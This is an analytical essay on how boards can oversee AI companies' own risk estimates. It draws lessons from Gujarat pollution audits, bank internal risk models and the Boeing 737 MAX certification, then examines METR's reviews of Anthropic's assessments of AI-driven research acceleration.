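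A committee that makes a joint forecast with its staff loses the chance to learn whose judgement to trust. Suppose the staff would have forecast inflation of 3% and the members 4%, and together they settle on 3.5%. Whether inflation turns out at 3%, as the staff expected, or at 4%, as the members did, the Bank's records show a miss of half a point. Economists have separate forecasts from the Federal Reserve's staff and its policymakers, so they can debate whether the policymakers improve on the staff's forecast. At the Bank of England, somebody would have to reconstruct the two views from old drafts and lists of judgements, which Bernanke's proposed study of errors would partly do.

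Sharing the work probably also changes how members treat the result. A member who has spent a month helping to write the forecast, and must soon defend it in public, has more reason to find it convincing than one who receives it from staff and can easily reject it. Neither review tested this, and the work may also help members understand the forecast's weaknesses better.

The IMF's experience suggests that separation is not enough if the board has only the staff's account. A separate staff forecast lets a committee learn from its disagreements only if members also record their own expectations. An oversight board would have the Bank's problem if it negotiated the wording of an AI company's risk rating without first recording its own rating. If the company proposed "very low", the board favoured "moderate" and they agreed on "low", later readers would see only the agreed rating and would not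 know that the two had disagreed.

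## What changes when the number comes from the party under review?

An AI company is a reviewed party, meaning the organisation whose conduct or product the board is judging, and it gains from a low estimate of its model's dangers because it can then release the model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. Economists at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England earn no more for forecasting 2% inflation than for forecasting 4%, and they have no product whose release depends on the forecast. They may still want to please a governor or stand by an earlier forecast, and some former members of the Bank's committee remembered colleagues choosing assumptions that suited the interest rate they wanted.

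A forecaster with nothing to gain will probably err in both directions, so over several years the errors partly cancel. But errors that come from self-interest mostly go in the same direction. If a company rates ten models slightly too low for the same reason, the average rating will be slightly too low as well.

Finding out how large such a bias is requires measuring the same thing independently. Researchers have done this for factories in India and for banks in Germany and the United States. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, official inquiries worked out what the regulator had and had not known.

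### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors probably skipped measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them little more than a formal review.

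Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

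Even if each plant has only a 20% chance of a re-test, when an auditor falsifies readings at ten plants, the chance that at least one is re-tested is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-test plants under the old system. The largest discrepancy they describe is for the dust and soot in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the re-tests found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the re-tests found only 19%. The auditors probably picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention, since the re-tests would also have clustered just under the limit if plants had been controlling their emissions to stay barely legal.

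Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39% of dust readings just under the limit, while re-tests put 14% there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at plants they had not chosen and were not paid by than at plants that paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Changing the terms of the job was enough to change much of what these firms reported, although some psychologists had argued that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial. That may still be true of how auditors see the evidence.

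The experiment cannot separate the effects of the package's parts, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Re-tests are a weak deterrent if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and without re-tests an auditor could take the higher fee and keep reporting as before.

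About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system were also emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the other plants, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The researchers have reason to think those readings were genuine.

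The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Honest numbers led those plants to cut pollution because they had reason to fear how the regulator would respond. According to its own records, the regulator ordered a plant to close or cut off its electricity, or threatened to, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

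Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software, so neither the regulator nor the auditor chooses who audits which plant. Industry pays a fixed fee. India's 2025 national audit rules also call for random assignment, according to TaxTMI. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid.

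### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators would like. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and required less capital for loans with lower estimates.

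Supervisors examined each of these models before a bank could use it to set capital. They also required the bank to have used the model internally for at least three years, and to check it every year against actual defaults. But many banks had more than a hundred models, with thousands of parameters between them.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the fact that German banks moved to the new rules one group of loans at a time. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two large banks, and both estimate its chance of default in the same year. The first bank has already moved its loans to manufacturers to the new rules, so its estimate determines how much capital it must hold. The second is still waiting for approval, so its estimate does not affect its capital. In such comparisons, estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that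 did not.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Estimates that did not affect capital showed no such bias, even at the same banks. The gap was largest where a lower estimate saved the most capital, and at banks that were short of capital.

The interest rates on the loans suggest that the banks knew more than they reported. Loans under the new rules had lower reported risk but carried higher rates, as one would expect for riskier borrowers. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates, for a much smaller set of loans, but the rates seemed to predict defaults better than the official estimates did.

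The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when those loans moved to the new rules. The problem was worst in loans made after the reform, which suggests that the new incentive affected how banks built and used their models. Someone choosing between two defensible assumptions may prefer the one that saves capital without writing down a number she believes is false. That kind of bias is harder to detect than a made-up pollution reading.

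American data allow an even closer comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each must report its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates from fifteen banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same borrower at the same time. Over a whole portfolio, estimated default probabilities could differ by up to one percentage point, enough to improve a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

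The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, which counts against the explanation that some banks are simply less cautious, and so both hold less capital and see less risk. It was also concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders can find out less. The risk estimates of banks with little capital were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, which is hard to explain by optimism alone. Together with the German results, this makes self-interest the most plausible explanation, though neither study had direct evidence of why an analyst chose a particular assumption.

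### A floor and a rival model

Regulators have tried two main remedies. One limits how much a bank can gain from its own estimate, and the other has the supervisor produce an estimate too.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, agreed on an output floor. To calculate required capital, regulators multiply each of a bank's assets by a risk weight and add up the results. Under the floor, the total a bank gets using its own models must be at least 72.5% of the total it would get using standard weights that apply to every bank.

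Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its total, which is €100 billion using standard weights and €60 billion using its own models. It needs €8 billion under the standard weights but only €4.8 billion under its models. The floor raises the total to €72.5 billion and the required capital to €5.8 billion, so the bank can't reduce its required capital further by reporting even less risk.

The floor limits the damage from a bad estimate but does not correct the estimate. If the right total is €90 billion, the bank should hold €7.2 billion and is still €1.4 billion short. If its models were right, it holds €1 billion too much and has less reason to prefer safe borrowers.

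The floor was only partly in force in 2026. The European Union is raising it in steps, from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. At 55% it does not yet affect the bank in the example, whose own total is 60% of the standard one. Britain postponed its version until January 2027. American law has been stricter since 2010, and a large bank there cannot use its models to lower its requirement below the standard one.

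The other remedy is the supervisory stress test. Each year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. The banks still supply the data on their loans, so the Fed's estimate is not fully independent, but a bank cannot lower it by changing an assumption in its own model.

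Banks complained for years that they could not see how the Fed reached its figures, and in December 2024 several of their trade associations sued. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and to take public comments on them and on the scenarios for the 2026 test. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the models, but banks could also learn which loans the models rate as safer than they are and make more of them. Publishing the models could therefore gradually give the banks under review some control over the Fed's figures.

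Plosser and Santos compared banks with each other, which takes fewer resources than building a rival model. But they warn that a bank that knows about the comparison may report the figure it expects the others to report. The estimates would then agree without being any more accurate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019 two of these planes crashed, killing 346 people. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had responded to a single faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the plane was about to stall.

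Congress allows the FAA to delegate part of its certification work to manufacturers, so Boeing employees checked parts of the 737 MAX's design on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from NASA, foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to review how it had certified the plane's flight controls. They published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

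The reviewers found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS even to judge Boeing's plan for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). This is a more basic problem than lacking a second test result, because a regulator that delegates must know which parts of a design are dangerous to decide which to examine itself. The FAA depended on Boeing for much of that knowledge.

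Boeing had also changed MCAS during certification, allowing it to move the tail surface that controls the plane's pitch by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. According to the review, as quoted by Reuters, the documents the FAA received did not evaluate the software "as a complete and integrated function". An FAA specialist could therefore have carefully read every page about MCAS and still not understood what it could do to the plane.

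After an eighteen-month investigation, the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, so the software got less attention than it needed, Good Morning America reported. A classification can have the same effect as a low score, since busy people take it to mean that they can focus on other things. In its announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

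Both inquiries also found problems that better information alone would not have solved. The international reviewers said the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the plane, and they found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA sometimes had an independent opinion from its own technical experts and overruled it.

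The House report came from the committee's Democratic majority, but the international review, which the FAA had requested, was also severe. Neither could compare the MAX with a similar plane that the FAA had certified without delegating, so they cannot show how much delegation raises the risk of a crash. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the international reviewers thought the amount of delegation would not in itself compromise safety if the FAA was sufficiently involved. Congress took a similar view in December 2020, when it left delegation in place but required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which company employees may act for it.

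### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI company, like a bank, designs the tools that measure its own risk. Its choices about tasks, attempts and thresholds can each be reasonable and still all bias the result in the same direction. If five such choices each lower the measured ability by 5%, the final score is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of what it would otherwise have been, even though no single choice would concern a reviewer.

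The company also pays the people who run most of the tests. An outside evaluator who hopes to be invited back faces a milder version of the Gujarat auditors' problem, even if the company doesn't pay them. Keeping evaluators away from the commercial side of the company may help. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit rating agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged risky securities more accurately than the team closer to the business.

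Access is perhaps the closest parallel between AI oversight and the FAA's oversight of Boeing. An AI company's oversight board learns which dangers deserve attention largely from the company, as the FAA did from Boeing. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out unfiltered platforms. A model may also change during testing or gain new tools afterward, much as MCAS became more powerful during certification.

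The comparison is weaker for measurement. A Gujarat auditor and an engineering college use the same equipment to measure the same pollutant against a limit written in milligrams. If the auditor's results are repeatedly much more favourable to the plant, somebody has probably cheated. AI capability evaluations have no such settled standard. Two competent teams can get very different results from the same model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. If a re-test produced a different result from the company's, people would argue about method before they could identify any bias.

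Bank supervisors can check a bank's own risk estimates by counting defaults, but they need many defaults to do it. Suppose a bank estimates that 0.3% of its borrowers will default in a year, and the true figure is 0.4%. With 16,000 borrowers, the bank's estimate predicts 48 defaults, and the supervisor would see about 64. If defaults are independent, chance alone moves that count by about 8 either way, so the gap is just large enough to be convincing. An oversight board can't check an AI company's estimates this way, because there will never be 16,000 comparable AI releases and the outcomes of most concern should never happen even once.

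AI models also change much faster than bank risk models. A German bank had to use a risk model internally for three years before using it to set capital, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. By the time a slow, thorough audit is finished, the model it examined might no longer be the company's most capable.

The other cases all involve a regulator with the power to refuse or punish. The FAA can withhold a certificate, a bank supervisor can reject a model, and in Gujarat about 10% of the plants that submitted audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. In the United States, no agency has to license an AI model before its developer releases it, so much of the threat of refusal has to come from an oversight board that can delay a launch, such as OpenAI's. If plants in Gujarat mainly cleaned up where they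 feared punishment, more accurate evaluations may change little at a company whose board has never delayed a launch.

It is also less clear whether an AI company benefits from a high number or a low one. A factory has no reason to exaggerate its pollution, but an AI company sells ability, and a claim that its model is dangerously capable can impress investors. Some of its staff joined because they worry about the dangers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own misalignment rating, which a company interested only in low numbers would not have done. Nobody has measured the net bias in AI companies' estimates as Duflo and colleagues did for pollution. The three cases are good evidence that self-interest can distort a number despite professional standards and official approval, but not of how much it distorts AI companies' estimates.

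### When the company knows best

A defender of the companies could reply that the party under review often knows the most, and that outsiders may produce a worse number. This happened in bank regulation. Basel I set the same risk weights for every bank, and no bank could manipulate them, but they took so little account of differences between borrowers that banks could earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital. Regulators turned to the banks' own models because the standard weights measured risk poorly.

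The earlier arithmetic shows how useful a less accurate estimate can still be. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 1 in the company's estimate and 3 in an outsider's unbiased estimate. The table gives the mean squared error for each way of using the two estimates, first when the company's estimate is unbiased and then when it is too low by 2 on average.

| | Company unbiased | Company too low by 2 |
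|---|---|---|
| Company's estimate alone | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Outsider's estimate alone | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Average of the two | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Best possible weighting | 0.9 | 3.2 |

Replacing the company's number with the outsider's would be a mistake in both columns. Combining the two numbers helps a lot if the company is biased. If it is not, even the best weighting gains almost nothing, and averaging the two equally makes the board's estimate much worse. A board rarely knows which column applies. If it knew the exact bias, it could add 2 to the company's figure and would hardly need the outsider's.

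In practice, the second number may be most useful for helping the board decide where to look. In Gujarat, a single re-test could not show whether an auditor was dishonest, because pollution varies from week to week, but many re-tests together could. Merely expecting re-tests also affected auditors. After one of their clients under the old system was re-tested, auditors reported more accurately at plants under that system, although the researchers had not told them that such re-tests were possible.

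Outsiders also become better informed with time. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing, a regulator could assign them for several years instead of one. That would suit AI companies, whose systems are hard to learn, but it would also give auditors time to become friendly with the client.

In the German study, the banks charged interest rates that reflected a better estimate of risk than the one they reported. A board could also look at the decisions in which a wrong estimate of its models' abilities would cost an AI company money, such as how many researchers to hire or what to promise a large customer. If the company tells its board that a model cannot do a junior researcher's job but has stopped hiring junior researchers because the model does their work, the board can see that something is wrong without running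 its own evaluation.

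## What have outside reviewers found when they checked AI companies' own assessments?

METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with the company's cooperation. It has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but has disagreed about whether the evidence showed this and about how close the company had come to one of its own thresholds. Nobody has re-tested AI companies' risk estimates at random, as engineering colleges re-tested factories in Gujarat, and these reviews are the nearest equivalent.

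The most useful of these reviews concern AI research acceleration, because both Anthropic and METR have given numerical estimates of it. For most other dangers, a reader can only compare verbal ratings such as "low".

### The staff survey of February 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it included Anthropic's own tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs that progress was speeding up, and a survey of how its staff used the model.

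METR published its review in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other objections, METR said that Anthropic had surveyed too few people, offered answer options that were too coarse, and framed the survey poorly. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey, meaning answers that match reality on average.

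A small survey can miss a sizeable minority view. Suppose a company asks 15 of its researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 15 say no. Even if 18% of the company's researchers would say yes, there is a 5% chance that 15 people picked at random would all say no (0.82¹⁵). Yes-or-no answers also hide how capable researchers think the model is. A researcher who thinks it could do half of a junior colleague's work has to answer "no", and so does one who finds it useless.

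Anthropic had also summarized the results in a way that counted one missing response as a negative one. This matters more in a small survey than in a survey of thousands, because the person who skipped the question might be the only one with doubts. Even a majority of negative answers wouldn't show that the model can't do the job, since one researcher may have found a way to make it do the job that her colleagues haven't.

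METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before that point, which could also be dangerous. Within six months, this was the main question between them.

Even so, METR accepted the "very low" rating. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. By May, however, it also had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. The absence of such reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated part of its research might keep quiet about it. METR's tests are better evidence, but some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic issued the report.

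A trustee who accepted the rating in February was therefore right, in METR's view, but had weaker reasons to accept it than the report implied. If she later concluded that the company's survey had worked well, she would be trusting a method METR considered poor.

METR published two versions of this review and recommends the original, which covers the report as METR received it. The updated version allows for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. Someone who read only the corrected report and the updated review would think better of Anthropic's first attempt than it deserved. METR also advised Anthropic to survey more people, change the framing, offer finer answer options, and report other evidence that could give earlier warning.

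### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

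Anthropic gave METR much better access than it had in May. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it received in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, headcounts, spending on AI agents, the amount of code that different teams produced, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

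According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and they are less sure about broader, vaguer ones. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely the staff could explain their estimates in public.

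METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Even if progress is "twice as fast", AI may therefore account for only part of the increase. Suppose Anthropic used to make 10 units of progress a year and now makes 20. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra 10, AI alone would have raised the pace to a little over 15, or about 1.5 times the old rate. If AI accounts for all of it, AI alone would have doubled the pace. METR's central judgement thus implies that AI has sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of between about 1.5 and 2, before allowing for METR's doubts about the doubling.

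### How the index produces 1.9

The most exact figure in METR's public report is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Analysts can use it to compare old and new models even if no single test suits both.

One way to measure acceleration is to fit one line to the scores of earlier models and another to the scores of later ones, then divide the slopes. Anthropic did a calculation like this in the spring. The scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had risen about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above that trend line. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable than Mythos, was only about one point above it, within the margin of error. At 1.9 times the earlier rate,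 Anthropic's best score would rise about 26 points a year.

The first line in that calculation was based on only eight models, so one unusually good or bad model can noticeably change the result. The result also depends on the dates chosen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the original index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies began to release reasoning models such as o1. A baseline that includes the years before such a change can make later progress look more exceptional than it is.

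Suppose a company gained 10 points a year for one year and 19 points a year for the next eighteen months, and now gains 29 points a year. Its progress is now about 1.9 times as fast as its earlier average of 15.4 points a year, but only about 1.5 times as fast as its fastest earlier rate. METR lists this kind of problem among the reasons its estimate might be too high, since Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

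METR also warns that the index favours tasks with verifiable answers, and that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical usefulness.

### Company figures and outside figures

Anthropic published several estimates of its own in the months before METR's report, and the table shows them beside METR's. The figures for the August report come from Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and those for the system cards come from thezvi.

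| Where the figure appeared | How much faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's August risk report, private version | Just under 2 times |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
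| METR's estimate from the index, November | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR staff's overall judgement, November | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise them) |

Some of these figures describe how fast Anthropic's models are improving for any reason, while the August report describes how much AI speeds up the research. Still, the company's estimates of 1.7 and just under 2 fall well inside METR's interval, so METR did not find a large understatement.

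Unreleased models seem to explain most of the difference between the Haiku card's 1.7 and METR's 1.9. According to thezvi, including Anthropic's recent internal models in the calculation raises the first figure to the second. If so, differences in method explain almost none of the gap. The gap is also small in index points. With an earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, going from 1.7 to 1.9 adds about 2.7 points a year, less than half the amount by which Mythos Preview alone exceeded the old trend.

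The Opus 5.5 card is harder to compare with METR's result because "at least 1.5" is a minimum, which an estimate of 1.9 does not contradict. The card also appeared six weeks before METR's report. Some of the 0.4 difference may come from newer models and some from Anthropic's choice to state a cautious minimum, but readers cannot tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

Anthropic finished training three of the recent internal models in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An analyst who mixes released and unreleased models has to date them all the same way. Suppose a company always releases a model two months after training it. If the analyst dates an older model by its release and the newest by the end of its training, 14 months of work will look like 12, and progress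 will seem 17% faster than it was.

Outsiders who could see only released models had reason to give a lower estimate than the company's. As thezvi observes, someone looking at the public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

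If METR's later figure is right, the independent estimates were too low in this case, and a board that preferred them because they were independent would have done worse than one that deferred to the company. But the outsiders' main problem was that they couldn't see the internal models. Once METR could, it reached much the same answer as Anthropic.

### When staff say they are twelve times as productive

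METR also had much higher figures from informal Slack polls, in which staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as supporting evidence and warned that they were hard to interpret. It concluded that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, far less than a casual reader would infer from the polls.

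A twelvefold gain in speed for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work on a new model 12 times as fast, and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before. The whole project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, as long as it used to, although most of the people working on it feel that they have sped up far more than twofold.

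The staff may also be wrong. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. The trial is good evidence that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. It is weak evidence about whether today's tools save time, because AI tools have improved greatly since then.

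Other workers report smaller gains than Anthropic's staff. METR's *Featured Research* includes a survey of 349 technical workers who used AI in early 2026. The median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR suspects even this may be too high. But these workers used older models and answered a different question, so the surveys don't show how much Anthropic's staff exaggerate.

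Another Anthropic measure tracks who does the work rather than how fast it goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. People were involved in every area the company measured.

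If that 26% had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, the work would have gone only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A doubling would therefore also require large gains on tasks that people still lead. That fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI helped mainly by assisting researchers and much less by working alone. However, both accounts come from inside Anthropic, which compiled its measure from its own Slack messages and other documents.

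### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic and METR nearly agree on how much AI has sped up progress, and their clearest disagreement is about how to describe that figure. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling in the rate of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in the private version, according to Brinsa, who writes about AI and business. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

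The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess. But a reader who knows only that the figure is below 2 might imagine 1.3 and think the company had far more room before reaching its threshold. Even a board member who has the full document might remember only that the figure is below 2.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the longer assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For this review, METR read the private version of the report and much other unpublished material.

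Both conclusions can be right, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But crossing the threshold can make an outside review compulsory even when the risk is low. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, yet it could decide whether the company has to invite a reviewer.

By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position, writing in its investor prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She notes that the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

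Her interpretation is reasonable, but the published numbers do not establish it. If one treats METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough guide to probability, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is a little under 40%. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could be higher than the average rate in METR's comparison. And the policy covers capabilities overall, while METR's index mostly reflects tasks with checkable answers. But if Anthropic's progress is still speeding up, as METR thinks possible, the ratio will not stay below 2 for long.

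McCandlish wrote on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. He is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as NDTV notes, so he is one of the two executives who approve the company's risk reports. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its position on the threshold. The board and the trust would then have two detailed accounts to compare, although the people writing Anthropic's will have read METR's first.

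### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

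The public can therefore read METR's verdict but cannot check much of the argument for it. METR acknowledges that people will have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Readers who used to depend on Anthropic for an estimate now depend on METR as well. That is an improvement if METR is competent and has less reason than Anthropic to favour a particular answer, but it does not let other experts find mistakes in METR's reasoning.

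METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. This matters because, without such bottlenecks, faster progress could speed up further progress. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident in its current one. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot tell which details changed METR's view or whether further details could change it again.

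thezvi infers that the hidden evidence makes the case for acceleration stronger than the public one. This is possible, since METR called the redacted material the most informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. A reader cannot safely assume that the missing pages all point the same way.

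McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. This argument has some force, since a precise account of what doubled one company's speed would help others do the same. But withholding the details also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and Anthropic alone decided what to redact. thezvi thinks Congress should demand the full report.

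The argument is a much weaker reason to withhold anything from the company's own board. Directors and trustees can keep secrets, and Anthropic could give them all 100 pages. If they read only the public version, they would know little more about the evidence than the public does.

### How independent is the second opinion?

METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements would be, because METR used Anthropic's index scores. If Anthropic scored its older models too harshly, its progress would look too fast in both organisations' calculations. METR checked the analysis and compared it with other internal records, but most of those records also came from Anthropic.

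METR's staff also spent much of the eleven weeks in discussion with two Anthropic employees. METR's report, as thezvi quotes it, describes them as probably the best informed people on the subject. Few others could have explained the data, so they were an obvious choice. But METR also read Anthropic's private estimate of just under 2 and reached about 2 itself. It may have done so because the evidence supports that figure, because it reasonably deferred to people who knew more, or because Anthropic's estimate influenced it too much. METR disputed the wording of the August report, which counts against simple anchoring, although people can dispute a conclusion and still stay close to the number behind it.

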